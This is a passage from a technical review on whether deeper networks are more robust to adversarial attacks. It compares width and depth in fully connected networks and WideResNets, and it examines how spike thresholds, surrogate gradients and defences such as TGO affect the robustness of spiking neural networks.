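|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 |
| 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 |

The deeper network starts with five times the capacity of the shallower one but soon loses this advantage. The formula describes only the order of growth early in training and leaves out interactions between weights, so the zero isn't a literal prediction. Measured capacity didn't match the formula exactly, but it fell faster in deeper networks and more slowly in wider ones.

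Kumano and colleagues recommend keeping L²/N constant as depth grows, which keeps the absolute rate of capacity loss the same. Going from 10 layers to 50 would then mean increasing the width from 1,000 to 25,000. A width of 5,000 would be enough to keep the proportion of capacity lost, tL/N, the same.

The theory assumes that the weights still look random, so it covers only early training. To see what happens later, Kumano and colleagues trained networks with skip connections on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The robust accuracies at an l∞ budget of 0.1 were:

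| Width | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

Width had a very large effect on robust accuracy, while depth had a small one. A network with five layers of 1,000 neurons has as many trainable weights as one with 20 layers of 500, but its robust accuracy was 16 points higher. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer reached 67.9% robust accuracy there with five layers and 66.8% with 20.

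The narrowest networks scored close to chance (10%), even though all of them had skip connections. So a network can be trainable in the mean-field sense, with gradients reaching every layer, and still not become robust.

### Earlier experiments on image classifiers

Depth has a better record in convolutional networks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training. According to *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, they multiplied the number of channels in a standard ResNet by ten for their CIFAR-10 experiments, and both clean and robust accuracy rose.

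Most later work on CIFAR-10 uses similar networks, called WideResNets. A WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. Its blocks all have skip connections and are grouped into three stages. Each stage after the first works on a smaller version of the image with more channels. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width.

Networks with skip connections can be very deep. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments with ResNets of up to 638 layers, and cites them as evidence that larger models are more robust. Their accuracies aren't comparable with most later ones because, as *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) notes, Xie and Yuille defended against targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong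 answer. Untargeted attacks are harder to resist because they succeed if the model picks any of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* also comes close to isolating depth by comparing a WRN-28-20 with a WRN-46-15, which is deeper but narrower. They took about the same time to train, and by the rule above the deeper one has only about 8% fewer parameters. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher with the standard training data and 0.66 points higher with additional data.

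Kumano and colleagues found the opposite at equal size. Their fully connected networks had between 125 and 1,000 neurons per layer, and the narrower ones were clearly too narrow for the task. Both of these WideResNets are very wide, so giving up some width for depth probably does little harm. The best balance between width and depth seems to depend on the architecture and on how wide the network already is.

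The position of the extra layers also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* removed blocks or channels from one stage of a WideResNet at a time, then trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Reducing either of the first two stages made the network less robust, but reducing the last stage by the same amount could make it more robust. Reducing the last stage too far lowered robustness, as happened when its width factor went from 4 to 2. Removing channels gave the same improvement as removing layers but with a smaller network, so the benefit isn't specific to depth.

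A larger search found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adversarially trained 343 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of seven depths for each of three stages. It did the same for 512 combinations of widths. Networks that required the same amount of computation differed considerably in robustness. The depth result is consistent with the stage-by-stage experiment, because if extra layers help early in the network but hurt near the end, the total number of layers will predict little about robustness.

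*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* found that wider networks were worse at keeping their answers unchanged under attack. Their robust accuracy could still be higher because an input counts towards it only if the network also classifies the original correctly, and wider networks classified more clean images correctly. A gain in robust accuracy from a larger network therefore doesn't always mean that the network is more stable.

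### The most robust models today

The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists these leaders:

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
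| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Swin-L is a transformer with 24 blocks. The leaderboard's newest entry is from 2024, so it may not include stronger models.

The leading CIFAR-10 network is far more robust than the one that scored 46% under PGD in 2017. It is also much deeper, but the rankings show that depth isn't the main reason, and differences in training evidently matter more. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists one WRN-70-16 in fifth place and another in 43rd, although they have the same depth and width. A WRN-28-10 is ninth, ahead of the second WRN-70-16, despite being narrower and having 42 fewer layers.

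All four leaders also use MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. An earlier WRN-94-16 without MeanSparse scored 73.7%, about 1.6 points lower than the version with it, although both networks have the same depth and width.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the l∞ budget and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate because about half of all the comparisons used an ordinary model with a related architecture, as no figure was available for the exact one.

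Researchers have also applied adversarial training to models other than image classifiers. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it to pre-train CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and to instruction-tune LLaVA, which answers questions about images.

### Separating depth from parameters, data and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.7% network as part of a study of how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 28 to 82 layers and 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificially generated images. They then fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect training images, is

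$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. For less realistic images, B and E are larger.

The formula has no term for depth, yet it predicted the losses accurately, including those on two sets of generated images not used to fit it. The networks ranged from 28 layers at width 12 to 82 layers at width 4. This suggests that, within this family, depth matters mostly through the parameters it adds. With only eight networks, however, the fit could easily miss an effect as small as one percentage point, about the size of the WRN-46-15's advantage.

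The study also found that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using the same training compute as the previous best network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million. The smaller network could process over three times as many images with that compute, and it was more robust. It was also deeper, but too much else changed to credit the improvement to depth.

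The available comparisons hold different things fixed:

| Shallower and deeper network | Held fixed | Also changed | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, MNIST | Width | 4 times the parameters | −1.9 points |
| 5 layers of 1,000 and 20 of 500, MNIST | Parameters | Half the width | −16.4 points |
| WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15, CIFAR-10 | Parameters and training time, roughly | Three quarters of the width | +0.7 to +1.0 points |
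| WRN-70-16 and WRN-82-8, CIFAR-10 | Training compute | Half the width, 30% of the parameters, more images | +0.9 points |

Only the second and third rows compare depth with width at a fixed size, and their results conflict. None of the rows includes a two-layer network, so they don't show how much a network gains from its first few extra layers.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a broader range of models and finds that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But this rate is an average over random perturbations, masks, common image corruptions and unusual renderings of objects. None of these is a worst-case perturbation, so the trend is weak evidence about robustness to an attacker. The study also relates robustness to total parameters, not depth.

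Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with more scale of any kind, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because an l∞ budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these tiny images show. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. From their answers, the team judged 727 images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

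## What happens to perturbations inside deeper spiking networks?

A spiking neuron's threshold can erase a small perturbation or turn it into an extra spike. Early experiments suggested that spiking layers mostly damp perturbations, but the direct evidence comes from one layer and one image. In a more recent measurement, errors spread through the layers of a deep spiking network. None of these studies varied depth while keeping everything else fixed.

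### What a threshold does to a small change

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and an attacker adds 0.06 to its input. If this raises its membrane potential from 0.5 to 0.56, the neuron still doesn't fire, and the next layer receives the same signal at that step. If it raises the potential from 0.95 to 1.01, the neuron fires when it otherwise wouldn't have. The next layer then receives a change of size 1, about 17 times the change that caused it.

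The closer a neuron's potential is to the threshold, the smaller the change needed to trigger the same spike. The layer gain therefore has no upper limit when the input can vary continuously, whereas a ReLU neuron never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

A changed spike can also shift later ones, because the potential resets when the neuron fires. For example, with a leak factor λ of 0.9 and a constant input of 0.35 per step, the potential rises to 0.35, 0.67, 0.95 and 1.20, so the neuron fires at step 4, resets to zero and fires again at steps 8 and 12. If the attacker adds 0.06 at step 3 only, the potential reaches 1.01 at that step, and the neuron fires at steps 3, 7 and 11, each one step earlier than before.

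The size of this change depends on the measure. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares two measures from earlier work. One counts the positions where the spike trains differ and takes the square root. In this example six positions differ, so the distance is about 2.4. The other compares average firing rates, and the difference is zero because both trains contain three spikes. The shift may barely affect a neuron in the next layer that adds up spikes over a long time, but a neuron that needs several spikes at the same moment may stop firing.

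Ding and colleagues also follow the error in the potential itself. If e(t) is the difference between the clean and perturbed potentials and Δxⱼ(t) is the change in the spikes from input neuron j, then

$$e(t) = \lambda\, e(t-1) + \sum_j w_j\, \Delta x_j(t) - r(t-1)$$

The term r accounts for resets. When only one version of the neuron fires, only that version drops back to zero, and the error jumps. Ding and colleagues leave r out to get a smoother measure. With a constant disturbance J at every step, the simplified error is

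$$e(t) = \frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}\, J$$

If a perturbation adds J to a neuron's potential at every step, the accumulated perturbation never exceeds 2J when λ is 0.5, or 10J when λ is 0.9. Without a leak, it grows by J at every step. But the leak limits the build-up of the image signal by the same factor, so these limits don't show that leaky neurons suppress the perturbation more than the image.

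Ding and colleagues prove that the simplified error stays bounded in proportion to the disturbance. But even a tiny error in the potential can flip a spike if the potential is near the threshold.

### Small changes can grow while large ones shrink

A simplified calculation shows how these effects could combine over several layers. Take very wide layers with random weights, ignore time and resets, and set the threshold so that half of the neurons fire. If a share p of the neurons in one layer change state, the share that change in the next layer is

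$$\frac{\arccos(1-p)}{\pi}$$

Changing 1% of the spikes moves the next layer's potentials by about 14% of their usual spread, and about 4.5% of the neurons are close enough to the threshold to cross it. Repeating the formula gives:

| Layers passed | Slightly perturbed input | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |

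The same layers enlarge a small difference and reduce a large one, so a spiking layer that shrinks one perturbation may not shrink perturbations of other sizes. After ten layers, a slightly altered image looks as different from the original as an unrelated image does, so a network like this would be useless as a classifier. Training can move potentials away from the threshold and make similar images produce similar spikes, so these percentages don't predict what happens in a trained network.

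### Evidence that spiking layers damp perturbations

Sharmin and colleagues argued in 2020 that ReLU neurons pass a perturbation on in proportion to its size, while spiking neurons reduce it at every layer. They tested VGG5 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, and VGG11 on CIFAR-100. For each architecture they compared a conventional network with two spiking ones:

- A converted network keeps the weights of a trained conventional network and replaces its ReLU neurons with spiking neurons that have no leak. The threshold of each layer is set so that firing rates imitate the ReLU values. These networks used 2,500 time steps.
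- A spike-trained network starts as a converted one and then trains for 15 more epochs with surrogate gradients. Its neurons had a leak factor of 0.99 and it used 100 or 200 time steps.

Both kinds of spiking network received rate-encoded images. For the black-box attacks, Sharmin and colleagues made adversarial images on a separately trained conventional network and gave the same images to all three. With an l∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps, the accuracies were:

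| Network | Test | Conventional | Converted | Spike-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | No attack | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| | White-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| | Black-box | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | No attack | 88.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| | White-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| | Black-box | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | No attack | 67.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
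| | White-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| | Black-box | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Spike training helped most against black-box PGD on CIFAR-10. Against one-step black-box attacks, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points in VGG5 but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points in the other two architectures. The converted networks did no better than conventional ones under black-box PGD. The conventional network was the most robust of the three network types under white-box attack on CIFAR-100, which Sharmin and colleagues attribute to differences in white-box attack strength across the network types.

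Attacks generated from a conventional network might work better against a conventional target, so Sharmin and colleagues also generated black-box attacks from spiking VGG5 networks. On PGD images from a spike-trained network, another spike-trained network scored 17.0% and a conventional one 13.8%, so a smaller advantage remained. On PGD images from a conventional network, the same set of tests gives 4.7% for the conventional target, 11.6% for the converted one and 9.7% for the spike-trained one. These figures differ from the table above for what appears to be the same test, and here the converted network did best, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

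### How much does one layer reduce a perturbation?

The claim about every layer rests on a small demonstration. Sharmin and colleagues passed a clean image and its adversarial version through ReLU neurons and through leaky spiking neurons, with no weights in between. The perturbation had an l2 size of 0.6 at the input and still 0.6 after the ReLU neurons, which leave positive pixel values unchanged. After the spiking neurons it was 0.3, averaged over time.

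This comparison doesn't show how much the image shrank. Suppose the threshold is 1, the input is constant and the potential resets to zero. Any input below 1 then needs at least two steps to trigger a spike, so pixel values between 0 and 1 become firing rates of at most 0.5. Such a neuron could halve the perturbation just by halving the contrast of the whole image, which wouldn't make the classification more robust.

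The accuracies are also evidence against repeated halving. If each of VGG11's 11 layers halved the perturbation but preserved the image, only 1/2,048 of the perturbation would remain at the end. Yet black-box PGD cut the spike-trained VGG11's accuracy from 64.4% to 16.5%. Either the reduction is much smaller in later layers, or the weights enlarge the perturbation again, or the differences between classes shrink along with the perturbation.

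### The effects of leak and time steps

In the spike-trained VGG5, Sharmin and colleagues found that more leak improved accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points as λ fell to 0.95. Clean accuracy varied by only about 2 points. They suggest that a leaky neuron is more robust because it fires less often. With a constant input I and a threshold θ, the number of steps before a spike is

$$n = \frac{\log\big(1 - (1-\lambda)\,\theta/I\big)}{\log \lambda}$$

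rounded up to a whole number. If the input is a fifth of the threshold, the neuron fires after 6 steps when λ is 0.99 and after 7 when λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.8 or lower it never fires, because the leak removes charge as fast as the input adds it. A leak can thus silence weak signals completely, including weak signals that an attacker has added.

Cutting the number of time steps from 150 to 50 also raised accuracy under one-step black-box attack by about 5 points, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. Much of this effect probably arises before the first hidden layer, where the network turns pixels into random spikes. For a mid-grey pixel that fires half of the time, the typical random error in its average firing rate is 0.071 over 50 steps, 0.041 over 150 and 0.011 over 2,000. The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031, which is less than the random error at 50 or 150 steps.

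This doesn't hide the attack completely, because random errors at different pixels largely cancel and an attacker's changes don't. Sharmin and colleagues offer the related explanation that fewer steps round the input more coarsely. Rounding the pixels to 2 bits instead of 4 before encoding gave a further improvement.

In converted networks, changing the number of steps between 300 and 2,000 made little difference. Over so many steps, a converted neuron behaves almost like ReLU. Consider a neuron without a leak that subtracts the threshold of 1 whenever it fires. A constant input of 0.5 makes it fire 1,000 times in 2,000 steps, and an input of 0.56 makes it fire 1,120 times, so its firing rate rises by the 0.06 that the attacker added. Over four steps, it fires twice in either case, and the change disappears. But if the input rises from 0.70 to 0.76, the neuron fires three times in four steps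 instead of twice, so its rate rises by 0.25, about four times the original change. With few steps, the firing rate is rounded coarsely, which can remove or enlarge a perturbation, as Lin and colleagues found in quantised networks.

Recent spiking networks often skip the random encoding and feed pixel values directly to the first layer. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with conventional ones of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using four time steps and no adversarial training. Under seven-step PGD, a conventional VGG11 had 30.7% accuracy, and one with binary spiking neurons and no resets had 24.1%. In a second architecture, the accuracies were 15.3% and 9.6%. These results support the view that random encoding produced much of the earlier advantage, although these spiking neurons also differ from the leaky ones that Sharmin and colleagues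 used.

An earlier study, *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019), found that spiking VGG-9 networks were less robust than a conventional one to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by 27.8 points in the conventional network, 35.5 in the spike-trained one and 43.5 in the converted one. Under black-box attack, the spiking networks lost less accuracy than the conventional one.

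The two studies computed their white-box attacks on spiking networks differently. In 2019 the team copied the spiking network's weights into a ReLU network and used that network's gradients, and in 2020 the team used surrogate gradients. Attacks made from spiking networks were stronger than those made from conventional networks in 2019, but weaker in 2020. Although the architectures also differed, the small white-box advantage on CIFAR-10 in 2020 may partly reflect a weaker attack.

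### Can limits on layer gain control the growth?

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) describes SNN-RAT, a method for training deep spiking networks that combines the nearly orthogonal weights used in some conventional networks with one-step adversarial training.

Limiting the weights controls perturbations less well when a threshold follows each layer. The gain between two spiking layers is finite because the smallest possible change is one whole spike. But one changed spike could in principle alter every output of the next layer at every time step, so a layer of N neurons running for T steps can have a gain as high as √(NT) by the square-root measure of spike distance. With 1,000 neurons and four steps, the gain can reach about 63 even with small weights, if enough potentials are close to the threshold. The gain from the pixels to the first spiking layer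 has no finite limit. Orthogonal weights therefore don't give a spiking network the guaranteed radius that they give a conventional one.

Penalizing the weights may still help on average. Wang and colleagues trained 16-layer spiking WideResNets on CIFAR-10, comparing ordinary adversarial training with SNN-RAT, which adds a penalty on the weights. The penalty raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.9% under seven-step PGD, and from 12.9% to 14.2% under 40-step PGD.

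### Why certified bounds widen quickly

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, trained spiking networks using bounds on what a perturbation could do. One part of their method works through the network from input to output, computing the lowest and highest potential each neuron could have. The neuron must stay silent if both values are below the threshold and must fire if both are above it. Otherwise its spike could be either 0 or 1.

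Uncertainty about which neurons spike can make the bounds on potentials much wider in the next layer. Suppose ten neurons each have a potential between 0.95 and 1.01, with a threshold of 1. All ten connect to the same neuron in the next layer, five with a weight of 0.1 and five with a weight of −0.1. Depending on which of the ten fire, that neuron's potential could change by anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of width 1, compared with 0.06 for each of the ten.

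Uncertainty also builds up over time. A neuron whose potential is between 0.95 and 1.01 either fires and resets to zero or keeps a potential of at least 0.95. A single interval can't leave out the values in between, so the bound has to cover everything from 0 to 1. The next time step then starts with a wide range even if the attacker changes nothing more.

Liang and colleagues tighten the bounds with a second pass from output to input, which replaces each step function with straight lines above and below it. They suggest that the all-or-nothing spikes make the bounds diverge quickly, and that this may be why training with small budgets helped most against larger attacks. However, they didn't measure how fast the bounds widened from layer to layer. Robust training worked better with three time steps than with more, and they suggest that the extra steps made the bounds too loose.

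The training worked despite the wide bounds. On 300 MNIST images, the strongest attack caused errors on 50.7% of images in an ordinary convolutional network and 13.0% in the robustly trained one. Robust training raised the error rate without an attack from 0.3% to 4.0%. These networks had only three or four weight layers, and the method doesn't guarantee their robustness. Images enter the network as random spikes, so any spike pattern is possible, and Liang and colleagues explain that no useful bound can cover all of them.

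### Neurons close to the threshold

Wang and colleagues trace the weakness of spiking networks to neurons whose potential is near the threshold. Their first theorem gives the probability that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ flips a neuron's state. For a neuron with potential V below the threshold θ, it is

$$P_{\text{flip}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - V}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.06, the probability is about 20% at a potential of 0.95 and practically zero at 0.5. The same formula with the sign reversed applies to neurons above the threshold. This describes random noise, whereas an attacker can push many vulnerable neurons over the threshold together.

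A second theorem divides the inputs into regions within which no neuron changes state, and bounds the output change by the steepest slope in any region the perturbation can reach. But a hidden layer's spikes don't change within a region, so the output of a network with binary hidden neurons changes only when the perturbation moves the input into another region. The proof compares two inputs in the same region, so the theorem doesn't limit the jumps in output that make spiking networks vulnerable.

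Wang and colleagues' defence, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), has two parts. It adds a penalty during training for every potential within a distance δ of the threshold:

$$\max(0,\; \delta - |V - \theta|)$$

The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, because a strong penalty at the start would stop the network from learning. The penalty reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

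TGO also adds Gaussian noise to the potentials, so that a neuron near the threshold fires probabilistically. Without noise, raising a potential from 0.95 to 1.01 would make a silent neuron spike. With the noise variance of 0.4 that Wang and colleagues use, it increases the firing probability only from 47% to 51%. But raising a potential from 0.5 to 0.56, which would not trigger a spike without noise, now increases the probability from 21% to 24%. Noise therefore spreads the sensitivity over many more neurons instead of removing it. The neurons in the 2018 study by Bagheri and colleagues also respond gradually.

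The 16-layer WideResNets, running for four time steps, had these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | TGO | No attack | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | No | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
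| SNN-RAT | No | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| SNN-RAT | Yes | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

With ordinary training, TGO appears to help a lot against FGSM, but almost none of the benefit remains after 40 steps of PGD. One likely reason is that surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold, so moving potentials away from it weakens the gradient the attacker relies on, even if the network is no harder to fool.

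Tests of TGO's separate parts support the same conclusion. In a VGG-11 trained with SNN-RAT on CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered it under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Noise alone raised accuracy under PGD to 9.1%, and the two together raised it to 9.3%. The larger gains on CIFAR-10 show that TGO can help adversarially trained networks, but they don't establish that having fewer neurons near the threshold is the reason.

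### Do errors accumulate through the layers?

Zhang and colleagues come closest to following a perturbation through a deep spiking network. They gave noisy CIFAR-10 images to a network with 17 convolutional layers and counted the neurons that switched between active and silent. The share that switched rose markedly across the layers as the noise became stronger. That share was much lower in a conventional network with the same architecture.

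The comparison with the conventional network needs some care because the measure misses some large changes in that network. A ReLU neuron whose value moves from 1 to 5 counts as unchanged because it is active both times, while a spiking neuron counts as changed whenever its single spike appears or disappears. Tests with random noise also provide little evidence about the effect of the worst perturbation of the same size.

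To reduce the errors, Zhang and colleagues let each neuron fire a burst of up to four spikes, firing more spikes when its potential is higher. In their full design, replacing single spikes with bursts raised accuracy under FGSM attack from 63.1% to 67.9%. A burst neuron's output still jumps by a whole spike at certain potentials, but one spike is now a quarter of the maximum output instead of all of it.

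*HoSNNs* (Geng and Li, 2023) also starts from the idea that errors in the potential spread through successive layers and can become large in deep ones. The method records each neuron's average potential over time on clean training images. When the network runs, each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its potential near that average. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 43.3% under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, against 0.5% for an ordinary spiking network. It was also trained on weak adversarial examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to controlling the potentials alone.

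### Average changes, worst cases and depth

The evidence for damping and the evidence for growth are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose ten neurons in a layer are close to the threshold. A typical perturbation might flip two of them, with effects on the next layer that partly cancel, so the perturbation could shrink on average. A certified bound has to allow for all ten flipping in the most harmful combination, even if no real input produces it. An attack will usually do more damage than the average and less than the bound allows.

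The available comparisons between networks don't isolate the effect of depth because they vary other factors too. Sharmin and colleagues used different datasets for VGG5 and VGG11, and their ResNet20 has skip connections. Liang and colleagues compared a three-layer fully connected network with a four-layer convolutional one. Measurements at successive layers of one network, such as those by Zhang and colleagues, show where errors arise but not whether a shallower network trained from scratch would have made fewer.

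The nearest thing to a depth experiment comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use the same type of block, but ResNet-34 has more of them. The share of clean accuracy that each network kept on corrupted images was:

| Type of network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 49.3% | 54.2% |
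| Spiking, single spikes | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| Spiking, bursts and a weight penalty | 45.2% | 50.2% |

The deeper version did better in every case, and the improvement was similar in conventional and spiking networks. If errors inevitably built up with each additional spiking layer, the deeper spiking networks should have done worse. But they also have nearly twice as many parameters as the shallower ones, which may explain the improvement, and these corruptions weren't designed to fool a particular network.

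## How robust are deeper spiking networks against strong attacks?

Early tests greatly overstated the robustness of deep spiking networks, because some of those tests relied on misleading gradients. In one undefended network, changing only the surrogate gradient used in the attack lowers the estimated robust accuracy from about 74% to 5%. The most successful defence starts with the weights of an adversarially trained conventional network, but the resulting spiking network is usually less robust to white-box attacks than the conventional one.

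### How depth weakens an attack

The 2018 attack by Bagheri and colleagues used exact likelihoods, but in a deep spiking network attackers usually follow surrogate gradients backwards through all the layers and time steps. Along a single path from the output to a pixel, leaving out the leak, the surrogate gradient is

$$w_L\, g(z_{L-1})\, w_{L-1} \cdots g(z_1)\, w_1$$

Here w is the weight of each connection on the path, z is the difference between a hidden neuron's potential and its threshold, and g is the surrogate derivative. The full gradient is the sum over all paths, including those that cross time steps.

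A common surrogate is a triangle of width γ:

$$g(z) = \frac{\max(0,\; \gamma - |z|)}{\gamma^2}$$

If a neuron's potential is 0.6 below its threshold, g is 0.4 with γ = 1 and zero with γ = 0.5. When g is zero, the path through the neuron disappears from the gradient, even though a perturbation might still make the neuron fire.

Errors in g compound with depth. If a surrogate overweights one path relative to another by a factor of 1.5 at every hidden neuron, the distortion is 1.5-fold after one hidden layer and 58-fold after ten. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly doesn't affect it. But overweighting some paths can make the sign wrong, and a gradient of exactly zero gives the attack no direction. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) encountered all-zero gradients and handled them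 by flipping input spikes at random.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, by Özdenizci and Legenstein, measures the effect of the surrogate on two spiking VGG11 networks. One comes from SNN-RAT training and the other from the conversion of an adversarially trained conventional network. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their accuracies were:

| Surrogate used by the attacker | SNN-RAT | Converted network |
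|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| g = 1 everywhere | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Triangle, width 0.25 | 90.2% | 51.0% |
| Triangle, width 1 (as in training) | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| Triangle, width 2 | 39.3% | 82.9% |
| Average firing rates | 51.5% | 46.7% |
| Best of 19 variants for each image | 32.8% | 41.4% |

The narrowest triangular surrogate hardly harmed SNN-RAT but was one of the better choices for attacking the converted network, while the triangle of width 2 showed the opposite pattern. When the attack uses the surrogate from training, the converted network seems far more robust than SNN-RAT, but most of that lead disappears when the attacker can try all 19 variants.

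### Checks for misleading gradients

Researchers commonly look for five signs that an attack's gradients are working:

- Several steps do more damage than one.
- White-box attacks do more damage than transferred ones.
- Larger budgets do more damage than smaller ones.
- With a very large budget, accuracy falls to almost zero.
- Random noise doesn't find adversarial examples that the attack misses.

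Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) provide a clear example of a failed check in *Attacking the Spike*. They attacked a spiking VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With the fast sigmoid surrogate, the attack fooled the network on 17.8% of images at a budget of 0.0062 and on 19.7% at a budget five times as large. With an arctangent surrogate, the same increase in budget raised the success rate from 61.8% to 99.0%.

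The converted VGG11 fails the transfer check. It scored 62.0% under 20-step PGD with the surrogate from training, but only 38.2% on adversarial images made for its conventional source network. The white-box attack was therefore weaker than one that didn't use the spiking network's weights. It still passed the first check, since 20 steps did more damage than one. With all 19 surrogates, accuracy fell to 19.7%, so passing one check is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

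Transferred attacks can also fail to reveal a weakness. Xu and colleagues used four attacks to make adversarial CIFAR-10 images on a conventional VGG-16, then tested the images on spiking networks and recorded the best success rate for each. That rate was 98.1% for a converted spiking VGG-16, 65.4% for a VGG-16 trained with surrogate gradients, and 14.4% for an SEW-ResNet, a spiking network with skip connections. But a direct white-box attack fooled the SEW-ResNet on 92.0% of images.

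*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that undefended SEW-ResNets rivalled several leading defences, and suggests that their sparse input gradients may explain this. It cites a theoretical result that attacks have less advantage over random noise when fewer gradient entries are non-zero. However, a zero in a surrogate gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores that pixel, so sparse gradients may weaken the attack without making the network more robust. Results from stronger attacks on SEW-ResNets support the latter explanation, although differences in training could also matter.

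### What stronger attacks found

Xu and colleagues compared seven surrogates on each network, and none was best on all of them. The piecewise exponential surrogate was among the weakest against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 but the strongest against a plain spiking ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

They also attacked four defended networks. They report attack success rates only on images that each network had classified correctly, so the robust accuracies below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the share of those images still classified correctly under attack by clean accuracy. All are for Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

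| Defence | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Weakest surrogate | Strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | VGG-16 | 89.2% | 74% | 5% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | SEW-ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 44% | 29% |
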